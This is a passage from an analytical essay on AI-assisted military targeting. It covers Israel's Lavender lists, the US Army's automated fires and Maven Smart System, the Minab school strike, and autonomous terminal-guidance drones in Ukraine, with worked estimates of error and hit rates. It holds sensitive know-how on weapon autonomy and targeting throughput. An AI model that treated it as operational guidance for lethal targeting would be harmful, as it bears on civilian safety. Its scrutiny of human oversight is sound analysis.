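| 50 targets a year, rising to 100 a day | Kochavi, on the record | Describes May 2021 and counts nominations, not strikes |
| Up to 37,000 people marked | Anonymous officers | The IDF denies that there was a kill list |
| About 20 seconds per check | B., an anonymous officer | The IDF says its rules require an independent examination |
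| About one identification in ten wrong | Anonymous officers, citing an internal sample | No independent audit |

Checking all 37,000 names on the list at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, so ten people working eight-hour days would finish in under three days. At five minutes per name, it would take about 3,080 hours, or four days for a hundred analysts. A shortage of reviewers therefore probably does not explain such a short check. B. said he handled dozens of targets a day, but at 20 seconds each even 90 would take only half an hour. Another officer gave Abraham a more likely reason, saying that for a junior militant "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it".

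If one name in ten is wrong, the list contains 3,700 errors. Let *c* be the share of errors that reviewers catch. Then:

errors left after review = 3,700 × (1 − *c*)

Reviewers who caught nine errors in ten would leave 370, and reviewers who caught half would leave 1,850. A check of sex can catch an error only if the wrongly marked person is a woman, and according to B., most of the errors arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. If women made up a tenth of the wrong names, *c* would be 0.1 and 3,330 errors would remain.

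B. was a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, but a male voice told him nothing about whether its owner belonged to Hamas.

The error rate of one in ten is uncertain. If the sample had 300 names, sampling error would put the true rate between about 7 and 13 per cent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 names. The choice of threshold could matter more. A rate measured at one threshold is a poor guide to the days when officers lowered it, when the share of errors was presumably higher. Abraham also describes the sample as a test of "affiliation with Hamas", which may be wider than membership of its military wing, the standard in the IDF's rules. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, found no indication of a process for correcting the model while the military was using it. If there was none, the same kinds of mistake would have kept recurring.

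### From a name on the list to an attack

None of these numbers is a count of people Israel killed by mistake. According to the officers, before an attack, staff had to enter a marked person into tracking software such as Where's Daddy?, which alerted an officer when the person seemed to have come home. Someone then had to consider the expected civilian deaths and choose a bomb. C., another officer, said that when an attack fell through, staff moved on to the next target because there were "another 36,000 waiting".

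In the IDF's account, much of the protection comes from the later steps, in which a commander decides whether to strike and staff must assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike individually. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, similarly regard the tools as only "a very preliminary" part of the process. Officers under pressure can work around such rules, so the written procedure does not disprove the testimony.

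Later steps also catch errors only if they use different information from the earlier ones. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with the same function as Where's Daddy?, and argues that a phone's location is not precise enough for a strike and does not prove who is carrying the phone. If Lavender marked a man because he was using a militant's old phone, a tracker following that phone would lead to the same wrong man. The Patriot crew had the same problem when it queried the Tornado's faulty transponder a second time.

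The officers say in *‘Lavender’* (2024), Transcend Media Service's repost of Abraham's article, that software also estimated how many civilians a strike would kill. They say it took the number of people living in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had supposedly left. If half had left, a house of ten counted as five, even if several displaced families were sheltering there. To save time, the army no longer watched houses to check how many people were inside.

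In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data fitting this description, which the military had apparently published by mistake in the source code of its evacuation website. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks, with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census and information on how people had moved. It also appeared to include operational data for projecting civilian harm, though Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the military used it for.

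The number of strikes that began with Lavender is unknown, and the officers' accounts conflict. One officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two, and that the army stopped it mainly to save bombs. Others said that the army approved the use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and that everyone on the lists was added to the tracking systems some weeks later. If E. is right, that bombing was ending at about the time the others say Lavender became central to it.

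### How much of the harm came from the software

The order of events suggests that permissive rules did a great deal of harm by themselves. Kingsley (2024), in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, reports that at 1 p.m. on 7 October the military leadership authorised mid-ranking officers to endanger up to 20 civilians in each airstrike. That was about two weeks before the reported approval of Lavender's lists. Country News' *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war*, which summarises the same New York Times investigation, adds that the military removed its limit on how many civilians its strikes could endanger each day. The Times reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, compared with Abraham's six officers. The limit of 20 civilians per strike agrees with the 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior militant that two of Abraham's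 sources described.

American practice against Islamic State was far stricter. Peter Gersten, a general in that campaign, said in an interview quoted by Transcend Media Service that the usual allowance for a low-level commander was zero civilian deaths. He needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

Some of the early bombing had little to do with identifying individuals. By the IDF's count, half of the 2,687 targets it struck in the first five days were "power targets", a category that includes residential towers and public buildings. Officers told +972 Magazine that the military hit them to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. Even a perfectly accurate Lavender would not have protected the people inside. In B.'s account, the limit on civilian deaths held back strikes regardless of whom the software nominated. He recalled that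 when the limit fell from 15 civilians to five, attacking became "really difficult", because a family at home was often enough to rule out a strike. The limit later rose again.

Still, the rules would have done less damage without a way of finding so many targets. The two multiply:

ceiling on civilian deaths = targets struck × civilians allowed per target

An allowance of 20 civilian deaths per target permits up to 1,000 deaths in strikes on 50 senior commanders and up to 40,000 in strikes on 2,000 junior militants. Abraham's sources said that in previous wars intelligence staff built cases by hand against a few dozen senior operatives. B. said the military did not know who the junior operatives were before the war, because it did not routinely track them. Dropping the old restriction to senior commanders would have added few strikes if nobody could find them.

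Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment makes much the same argument in the NZ Herald, where he attributes the higher death toll to looser casualty limits combined with faster targeting and doubtful accuracy. The International Committee of the Red Cross warned more generally in October 2026 that AI could reproduce harmful or unlawful targeting policies at greater speed and scale, according to GreatReporter.

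The IDF told the same reporters that its tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage". Better-organised intelligence can expose a mistaken identity, and RUSI accepts that machine learning could in theory make analysts much more accurate. Even B. trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Under the old rules, Lavender might have saved lives by helping analysts to rule people out. But the officers say the army used the time saved to approve more targets. The IDF claimed greater precision but gave no error rates in its explanation, with or without the software.

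Casualty totals can't settle the matter either. According to GreatReporter, the military intelligence database listed about 8,900 militants as dead or probably dead by May 2025, when Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths, which implies that about 83 per cent of the dead were civilians. Israel rejects the figures, the database may omit some fighters, and the total covers every kind of attack, including those that involved neither program. On the evidence available, the decisions to treat every junior militant as a target and to accept many civilian deaths for each one probably mattered most. The software made it practical to apply those decisions to thousands of people.

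### Why air strikes bear on land targeting

Most of the strikes in these accounts came from the air, but targets are nominated before anyone chooses a weapon, so the same list can supply targets to an air squadron or an artillery battery. Israel used both aircraft and heavy artillery to support its troops once they entered Gaza. The choices behind Lavender have close equivalents in the American land doctrine described earlier. Officers who set Lavender's threshold did much the same job as a commander who approves target selection standards. A fixed civilian allowance could go into standing attack guidance, although the IDF says its procedures forbid striking by category.

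Checking targets is often easier for a land force because many of them are objects, such as howitzers, that an officer can recognise on drone video. Video of a man entering his home cannot show whether he belongs to an armed group, so the officer would need the intercepted calls and other intelligence behind the rating, and enough time to review them.

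## Automated fires and the Maven Smart System, from army exercises to Iran

The US Army has worked for years to shorten the time between spotting a target, such as a howitzer, and shelling it. In 2020 it linked satellites to artillery at Project Convergence, an exercise at Yuma, Arizona. According to Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*, General Mike Murray, head of Army Futures Command, said experiments had cut the time between detection and opening fire from "tens of minutes" to less than 20 seconds.

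### What the Army automated in 2020

The trade publication C4ISRNET (2020) described the chain. Satellite data went to a ground station in Washington state, where a team identified the threat and produced coordinates precise enough to fire on. The station sent these by satellite link to Yuma, where they appeared in the soldiers' map software. A program called FIRESTORM recommended a weapon, a person approved the recommendation, and the data went to the gun crew. The Army and its partners ran the chain 350 times.

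Software handled the passing of coordinates almost entirely, so people didn't have to read out or retype numbers, and it did most of the work of choosing a weapon. C4ISRNET's *Inside the Army's futuristic test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* describes how FIRESTORM kept two weapons from firing at the same target, which operators otherwise had to sort out by telephone. The satellite steps still needed people. Breaking Defense called the 2020 system "only partially automated", and engineers were building prototypes that would let a ground station request a picture and receive it directly.

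In the first engagement, FIRESTORM recommended a long-range cannon, the operators agreed, and the cannon fired at a target 40 kilometres away. The steps from identifying the target to sending the orders took less time than the shell's flight. If the shell averaged 400 metres a second, it was in the air for 100 seconds. It would then hit the target about two minutes after detection if those steps took 20 seconds, and nearly 22 minutes after detection if they took 20 minutes.

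A howitzer that moves after five minutes escapes the slow chain but not the fast one. With the fast chain, the howitzer would still be there even if the approving officer took an extra minute to study the picture. Most of the benefit therefore came from automating clerical work, and the Army could have kept a fairly careful human check without losing much of that benefit.

Janes, a defence publisher, reported that the Army seemed to have reached its goal of cutting the time from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. It also reported that a series of misfires raised tension at the site and led people to ask whether the network was a single point of failure. Murray's figure measures only speed, and a desert range with no families living beside the targets is a poor place to learn how often an approver would catch a wrong target.

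### The Maven Smart System

Meanwhile, the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, a headquarters that commands several divisions, was working with software companies on a broader tool, the Maven Smart System. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how the corps developed it through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The corps's commander, General Michael Kurilla, told his staff in 2020 that he wanted the first "AI-enabled Corps", according to *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* in Army Times. He later took over US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, and used elements of Maven there.

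Maven is a decision-support system made by the software company Palantir. It merges more than 150 kinds of input, including video, satellite images, radar and radio signals. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* describes how image-recognition software then detects and classifies people, vehicles and equipment, and attaches a location to each, after which Maven nominates targets to its users and another tool recommends a weapon for each target. Planners do all this by clicking and dragging in a single program. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, the program condenses hours or days of work into minutes. Maven also uses large language models, including Anthropic's Claude.

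The CSET study describes the older firing process as manual and error-prone. Staff had to collect and process data, seek permission, match a munition to the target and pass the permission on, often across separate systems. According to a later CSET report, a corps team of 20 using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Most of those 2,000 were presumably not weighing whether to strike, so the amount of human judgement need not have fallen a hundredfold too. But a clerk retyping coordinates sometimes notices that they fall on a hospital, and with fewer people seeing each target, there are fewer chances to catch such errors.

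### A thousand decisions an hour

In a passage quoted by Army Times, the CSET study describes the ultimate goal as helping a commander "process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour". At that rate, one person would have 3.6 seconds for each decision (3,600 seconds ÷ 1,000). A team of 20 would have 72 seconds for each, more than three times as long as the Israeli officer B. said he spent on a name from Lavender, but only if all 20 were on duty and did nothing except decide. If they worked in three shifts, about seven would be on duty at any moment, with roughly 24 seconds for each decision. Allowing five minutes per decision would require 83 people on duty.

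The "tactical decisions" presumably include sending a drone to look at a wood or telling a battery to reload, so these averages are less alarming than they would be if every decision were an approval to strike. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 are strikes. Twenty people have 1,200 minutes between them each hour. If they spend one minute on each of the other 980 decisions, they have 220 minutes left, or 11 minutes per strike. An army that adopts the aim should therefore say how many of the decisions may be approvals to strike, and reserve time for them. Sandboxx claims that Maven can nominate up to 1,000 targets an hour. This may be a loose version of the same aim, but 1,000 targets an hour would be far harder to supervise than 1,000 decisions of all kinds.

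### The pace in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave the figure of 2,000 targets in 96 hours in a sworn statement to a federal court in Mississippi. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* quotes him as saying that Maven "enabled" the strikes. Common Dreams applies the same words to the Grok Gov Model, a version of a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI that runs inside Maven. It matters which one Stanley meant, because Maven covers the whole targeting workflow and the language model might have done much less. Stanley also had a reason to stress how useful the software was, because the government filed his statement to support its side of a lawsuit.

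Other counts fit his total fairly well. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the first day at more than 1,000 targets. Al-Monitor (2026) cites CSIS for a later pace of 300 to 500 a day. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives a White House total of more than 13,000 in 38 days.

| Period | Targets struck | Average per hour | One every |
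|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 42 | 86 seconds |
| First 96 hours | 2,000 | 21 | 2.9 minutes |
| After three weeks | 300–500 a day | 13–21 | 2.9–4.8 minutes |
| First 38 days | 13,000 | 14 | 4.2 minutes |

On these figures, American forces struck as many targets on the first day as on the next three days combined. The first day's target list could draw on records that analysts had built up over years, so its length reflects those records as well as the software's speed. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but the strikes also required aircraft, missiles and the older target records.

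Even on the busiest day, the rate was far below 1,000 strikes an hour. Four reviewers on duty could have kept up with 42 targets an hour, spending five minutes on each, yet American forces hit a school that day.

### The school at Minab

The Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school stood next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Late in the morning of 28 February, teachers were sending pupils home because the war had begun. Many children were still waiting for their parents when the first missile struck, and a second hit soon afterwards. A third probably landed close by, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. It identifies the missiles as Tomahawks, cruise missiles that only the United States is known to have in this war.

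Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. At least 95 others were wounded. Iranian officials first put the toll at 168, and the local prosecutor later revised it to 156, including an unborn child.

President Trump suggested that Iran might be to blame. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary American military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Centcom officers had created the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Pentagon has not published the full investigation, so most of what follows comes from anonymous officials.

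The building had once been part of the base. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, reports that commercial satellite images show walls and entrances separating it from the base by 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. In 2019 an American analyst logged changes at the site in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. According to Harici, a Turkish news site, the military still depended on an old database because its replacement was years behind schedule.

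The main record continued to describe the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. In a July letter to Pete Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine complained that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" despite the analyst's concerns. He asked what procedure analysts have for challenging a target and what happens after they do (Kaine, 2026).

The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports a New York Times finding that targeting staff used imagery that was about seven years old and did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial image from 2018. The staff may have used older or poorer pictures than the finding suggests, or failed to recognise what was in them.

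In the last days of February the administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, which left little time to finalise targets. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites sources who say senior commanders bypassed database warnings about out-of-date intelligence. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets. Common Dreams, summarising an earlier CNN report, adds that the warnings notified senior officials that the targets "needed to be re-vetted".

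Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, another possible check, by roughly 90 per cent, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. The officials cited by the Los Angeles Times said no member of these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were not compulsory but had become routine, and it is unclear whether one would have caught the mistake.

Legal criticism centres on the duty of precaution. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In a non-binding September report, UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

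### What part the software played

Nobody has produced evidence that a machine chose to fire at the school or that the missiles were launched without human approval. On the day the preliminary findings became public, Admiral Brad Cooper, Centcom's commander, wrote that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Humans apparently did make the final decision at Minab, working from a false record.

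Officials told the Los Angeles Times that staff entered the site into Maven under its old classification, and that it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Much of the work of preparing target lists, which had taken staff hours in earlier wars, took several minutes with Maven. Some Centcom personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it's not clear why, and the officials thought these personnel had relied on it too much.

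Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. A person familiar with the matter said the company has since added a feature that re-reviews the intelligence behind a target and has already caught some anomalies. If so, a useful automatic check was feasible, at least within months. The people who assumed they already had one were wrong about the product, but right that software could do it.

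Their expectation is also hard to reconcile with the reported warnings, which The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) places in the Pentagon's target-development platform. Perhaps that platform flagged the old records but the warnings did not carry over into Maven, so commanders saw them and the staff further down did not, though this is a guess. Other open questions are whether an algorithm or a person ranked the school among the first day's targets, whether a language model handled its record, and how long anyone looked at it before approving the strike.

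Semafor's sources blame humans, not AI. The evidence so far supports them insofar as people kept the bad record and approved it without proper scrutiny. But relying on a program for a check it does not perform is a human error that can occur only when there is a program, so the two explanations overlap.

### Speed or bad data

Those who blame the data can point out that the record had been wrong for about nine years, and that a staff working from it slowly would have picked the same building. Semafor notes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared old satellite photographs with new ones. If Kaine is right about the revalidations, the target also passed reviews in peacetime, when nobody was in a hurry.

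However, old records are normal in a large database. A former defence official told the Guardian that specialists designate buildings years in advance and may not look at them again until someone considers a strike (reposted by Reader Supported News as *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*). The last review before an attack therefore has to catch whatever has changed, and according to CNN's sources, commanders skipped the warnings that should have prompted that review.

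Both conditions seem to have been necessary. If one record in 100 is badly out of date, a list of 1,000 targets contains ten such errors. A fresh review that catches nine in ten would cut that to one. Better databases would put fewer errors on the list, but a commander who adds targets faster than staff can check them would lose some of that gain.

The commanders had a military reason to hurry. They wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before Tehran could respond, and a missile unit left for the second day might have fired on the first. But buildings do not move, so staff can check them before anyone orders an attack. At an hour per target, 25 analysts could check 1,000 targets in a 40-hour week. If the commanders did not have a week, they could have sorted the targets by the age of the intelligence and held back those with the oldest records. The reported decision to go ahead anyway seems to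 me more damaging than the pace of the software, though more time would have helped only if analysts had used it to get a current picture or find the note from 2019.

The military has also been slow to learn from the error. Cohen's sources said that Centcom restricted the investigation's findings to a few officers while its forces were still striking Iran, and that nobody had ordered the usual in-depth review by the Defense Intelligence Agency. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. The investigating officer reportedly submitted findings in April. In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, in The Straits Times, reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to delay publication until after the elections at the earliest. Baum and Laux use the term "asynchronous control" for reviewing mistakes to improve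 later strikes, which does little good if the people planning those strikes cannot read the review.

### From cruise missiles to army guns

Much of an army's shooting is unlike the attack on Minab. When a drone spots what looks like a howitzer, the information is seconds old. The main danger is that the object is a decoy or a tractor, which checking a ten-year-old file would not reveal. Delay also does more harm, because the gun may drive off and shell the bridging site again from somewhere else. A brigade has far fewer lawyers and imagery specialists than Centcom, so it could not copy Centcom's layers of review even if they had worked.

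The resemblance is much closer when a corps uses long-range rockets against depots, headquarters and bridges. Those targets don't move and may come from the same databases as the Minab record. The Army already treats a report on a mobile target as expired once the target's dwell time has passed, and it could set a similar limit for buildings. At Minab, commanders could reportedly bypass a warning. A stricter system would block an expired target from going forward until an analyst attached a recent image. Commanders would want to be able to override the block in an emergency, and the Army could require them to sign a written reason, much as Hegseth's counter-drone memo requires of officials who refuse a request.

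*Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*, from the U.S. Army, describes plans in early 2026 for a standard eight-hour course for soldiers who will operate Maven. Eight hours may be enough to learn the controls, but Hawley's work on Patriot suggests that operators also need to know how the system can go wrong. For Maven, that includes where a target record came from, how old it is and which checks the software does not make.

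The decision to fire usually relies on some old data, even when the detection is new. A drone can locate a howitzer to within a few metres, but the staff still need a map or a list of protected sites to know whether the building behind it is a school. If that record is ten years out of date, the officer who approves the shot may be mistaken about who is next to the howitzer, even if its position is correct.

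## Strike drones in Ukraine that finish the attack without a radio link

A drone pilot in Ukraine usually has a more recent picture of the target than the staff who approved the Minab strike had. A common weapon there is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft carrying explosives that a pilot steers into the target by live video. The pilot can see who is standing beside a howitzer at that moment. But the video often cuts out over the last few hundred metres, when the pilot might otherwise notice that something has changed.

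### How jamming pushed software into the last stretch of flight

Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officers and drone makers for CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). She describes portable jammers that protect valuable equipment by drowning out radio signals within 200 to 300 metres. Hills and buildings also block the signal, and Ukraine's jamming frequently disrupts its own drones. Even a working link can have a delay of two to three seconds. With that delay, a truck travelling at 40 km/h is 22 to 33 metres ahead of where the pilot sees it.

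Terminal guidance, software that steers a weapon to its target over the last stretch of flight, gets round both problems. The pilot finds a target on the video, confirms it and tells the software to lock on while the drone is still outside the jammer's range. The software then follows the target and steers the drone towards it, even if the link fails. While the link lasts, the pilot can make small corrections. The Decoder describes an early video that appears to show the software steering a drone into a Russian tank after jamming broke the connection to the person who had flown it close.

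Bondar calls Ukrainian practice "human-in-the-loop", but she also writes that a drone that has locked onto its target proceeds "without a human in the loop". As with the AMRAAM missile, whether a human is in the loop depends on the step of the attack.

Both sides also get around jamming without software, by flying drones that trail a thin optical cable. The pilot keeps the video feed until impact, but the cable limits range and can snag or break. Near a jammer, a drone that relies on radio often can't be controlled at all without software. This is a good argument for letting software finish an attack that a pilot has begun, but a weaker one for letting it choose the target.

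### Holding, searching and free choice

Terminal guidance can leave a person with three quite different amounts of control:

- Holding: a person picks one particular truck, and the software follows it.
- Searching: a person sets an area and a class of target, such as artillery, and the software picks the individual gun.
- Free choice: the software picks a target although no person has chosen one or set a class.

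When a drone only holds a target, the pilot is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, since no attack happens until the pilot picks the target. When the drone searches for a target itself, that decision is replaced by anticipatory control, in which people choose the class of target beforehand, much as a commander does with a standing list of high-payoff targets. Searching works best where the target class is easy to recognise and civilians are absent.

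A drone that searches for targets also has the problem Patriot had, where enemies were rare and friends were common. Suppose 100 vehicles use a road and 20 are military. Software that recognises 70 per cent of the military vehicles and mistakes one in twenty civilian vehicles for military ones will flag 14 military vehicles and 4 civilian ones. More than a fifth of its targets would be civilian, although its error rate sounds low. On a road with no civilian traffic, the same software would flag no civilian vehicles.

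### Where the known systems fit

Most of the documented systems hold a target that an operator has already picked. The Institute for the Study of War found in June 2025 that drones with machine-learning features still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. Russia's Lancet is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it has a target and then dives on it. Operators have generally picked its targets by video. Its maker, ZALA, has advertised that it can find targets unaided. Footage from 2023 seemed to show software holding a lock during the dive, but it does not show that the Lancet can find a target by itself.

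The Ukrainian Saker Scout's reputation goes well beyond its documented use. Shephard Media's *Ukraine approves artificial intelligence-enabled Saker drone for use in combat* reports that the defence ministry approved a reconnaissance drone that finds targets and passes their coordinates to accompanying FPV drones, which automates the "find" step. The maker says the drone has also attacked by itself. According to The Decoder, New Scientist reported in 2023 that the Scout was attacking in autonomous mode, against objects such as tanks and not people, with no confirmed casualties. DailyAI's *Drones are killing Russian soldiers autonomously in Ukraine* reports that a company spokesperson conceded this mode was less reliable than having an operator involved. These attacks would count as searching, but the evidence for them is the maker's own claim.

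More recent accounts describe drones searching for targets as routine. In *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026), Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, says Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and "use AI to direct them onto Russian military targets as they find them". Recent attacks have hit supply vehicles on roads to southern Ukraine and Crimea. Civilians presumably use some of those roads, so the proportion of military traffic matters a great deal. It is unclear whether an operator confirms each vehicle.

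The best-known claim that drones came close to choosing their own targets comes from Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, founder of the Ukrainian company Aero Center. He described the test to reporters, and New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) made it widely known. According to Glavcom's Ukrainian summary, *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, ten drones flew three to five kilometres and then switched to what he called "Terminator" mode, set to destroy whatever their recognition software found in a defined area. Operators had no video and could not intervene. Piloted drones sent in afterwards found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

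Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and there is no recording of the attack. The date is also uncertain. Glavcom places the test two years earlier, which would be mid-2024, but also says it happened during a Ukrainian counter-offensive. The counter-offensive around Bakhmut was in 2023, and by mid-2024 Russia was attacking nearby Chasiv Yar. Kokhanovskyy may have described the event accurately but got the date wrong. However, he also makes drones and has a reason to advertise what they can do. If his account is right, a person set only the area, and the target class was anything the software could recognise.

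Russia's V2U is the strongest candidate for a drone that regularly chooses its own targets. Hubina's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025) reports that, according to Ukrainian military intelligence, the drone's key feature is "its ability to autonomously search for and select targets". Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) dates its first known combat use to February 2025, but notes that the Ukrainian account of its autonomy may not be true. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* cites an estimate by a Ukrainian commentator known as Serhii "Flash" that the V2U flew 30 to 50 sorties a day in May 2025.

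By April 2026, Bondar thought it likely that Russia had fielded a fully autonomous system. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* cites Ukrainian analysts who found that intercepted V2Us had no components through which an operator could control them. That is good evidence that nobody can stop a V2U after launch, but a drone without a radio might be flying to fixed coordinates. The evidence that the V2U selects its own targets is its onboard computing and observed behaviour. Neither shows what instructions its users gave it, so it could be searching for a set class of target or choosing freely.

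### What the hit-rate estimate means

Bondar's 2025 report estimates that autonomous guidance raises the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. To turn that into drones, divide:

average drones per hit = 1 ÷ hit rate

| How the drone attacks | Hit rate | Average drones per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control, general estimate | 10–20% | 5–10 |
| Manual control, highly skilled pilot | 30–50% | 2–3.3 |
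| With autonomous guidance | 70–80% | 1.25–1.4 |

At a hit rate of 75 per cent, the middle of the top range, each hit takes about 1.3 drones. Bondar's interviewees similarly said that units need one or two drones per target, down from eight or nine. A brigade with 100 drones could expect to hit about 75 targets instead of 10 to 20. But the gain is much smaller for the best pilots, who already need only two or three drones per hit, so the software largely makes up for a shortage of skill.

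A calculation shows how jamming could produce such a large difference. If the link lasts to impact on three flights in ten, and a pilot with a working link hits half the time, the hit rate is 0.3 × 0.5 = 15 per cent. With terminal guidance, the link has to last only until the drone locks on to the target. If it does so on nine flights in ten, and the software then hits five times in six, the hit rate is 0.9 × 0.83, or about 75 per cent. If the enemy's jamming reaches farther out and only half the drones lock on, the rate falls to about 42 per cent, so the estimate applies only to the jamming conditions at the time it was made.

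The estimate comes from interviews rather than published flight data. Bondar says several people from different military organisations and companies agreed on it, but manufacturers benefit from a high figure, and people could be repeating a number that nobody has measured. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, a year when it built nearly two million drones, so early experience may have come from unusually capable units. It isn't clear whether both rates count every launch. If the higher rate excludes drones lost on the way, the comparison overstates the software's benefit.

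The report also gives inconsistent figures for the gain. It puts a guided strike at three to four times more likely to succeed, but a rise from 15 to 75 per cent is fivefold. Three to four times 15 per cent would be 45 to 60 per cent, or roughly two drones per hit. Two drones per hit would still be a large saving and may be a safer figure for planning.

### What 2026 adds

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes a September 2026 trial in which seven companies took part. Brave1 is the government's defence innovation cluster. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each company needed two hits in up to three attempts, and six of the seven passed.

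This fits Bondar's estimate, though loosely. If *p* is the chance of a hit on each attempt, the chance of at least two hits in three is:

3*p*² − 2*p*³

If the true hit rate were 75 per cent, each company would have an 84 per cent chance of passing, so about six in seven should pass. At 15 per cent, the chance would be only 6 per cent, and probably none would pass. But a true rate of 60 or 90 per cent could also have produced six passes, and the ministry's account does not mention jamming, decoys or bystanders. The trial is good evidence that several products can hit a moving vehicle on a range.

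The ministry also says that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of the year. This suggests that the technology works often enough for units to use it widely, but the increase doesn't establish the hit rate, because launches may also have increased tenfold. The evidence for 2026 from a test range and from growing use is encouraging, but no published field rate confirms the figure of 70–80 per cent or replaces it with a lower one.

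### Between lock and impact

The time a drone flies without human judgement depends on how far from the target it locks on. At an assumed 20 metres a second, a drone that locks on at 500 metres flies for another 25 seconds, and one that locks on at a kilometre flies for 50. Even with a good link, a pilot with a delay of two to three seconds could not affect the last 40 to 60 metres. Losing the link at 500 metres therefore removes about 22 seconds in which a pilot could have changed the drone's course.

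A soldier can surrender in 22 seconds, and it is unlawful to attack someone who has clearly done so. Bondar's 2025 report opens with a captured Russian who said he saw only drones, not Ukrainian soldiers, until he surrendered. A pilot who sees a man raise his hands can turn the drone away. Software that follows a shape can do the same only if it recognises the gesture and is programmed to break off, and nothing in the public descriptions of these products suggests that it can.

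A civilian may also come near the target. Artillery carries some of this risk too, but an officer who orders a shell can check the place it is meant to hit, while a pilot who locks on to a moving truck can't be sure where the truck will be when the drone reaches it. At 40 km/h, the truck covers more than 500 metres in 50 seconds, far enough to go from an empty road into a village. Pilots could reduce the risk by refusing to lock on to vehicles heading for houses, or by locking on later, although this means flying the drone closer to the jammer first.

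Attacking a decoy usually wastes only a drone. A pilot who gets close enough to see that a howitzer is plywood can break off and look for another target, whereas software may hold the lock and hit the plywood. Bondar's findings credit AI with countering decoys that deceive the human eye, but elsewhere she says decoys confuse both algorithms and operators. She gives no error rates that would show which are fooled more often.

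The same software can also weaken judgement before the lock. In *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, a Radio Svoboda report, Kuzakov and Martyshchenko (2026) quote a soldier praising a system that spots a target a kilometre away and draws a box around it, even when "you may not even see this target". A pilot who locks on to a box without seeing what it contains cannot independently check the label, much like the Israeli officer who heard only a male voice. The pilot could fly closer to look, but might lose the link.

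Bondar reports that soldiers can now learn to use the autonomous features in half an hour to a day. This lets more people fly the drones, but half an hour is probably too short to learn when to distrust the automation, a skill Hawley wanted Patriot crews to have.

### The harm from drones that lose their way

The main reply to these worries is that a drone without terminal guidance does not become harmless when its link fails. It may crash, or fly on, with its explosives aboard. The average number of misses for each hit is:

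misses per hit = (1 − hit rate) ÷ hit rate

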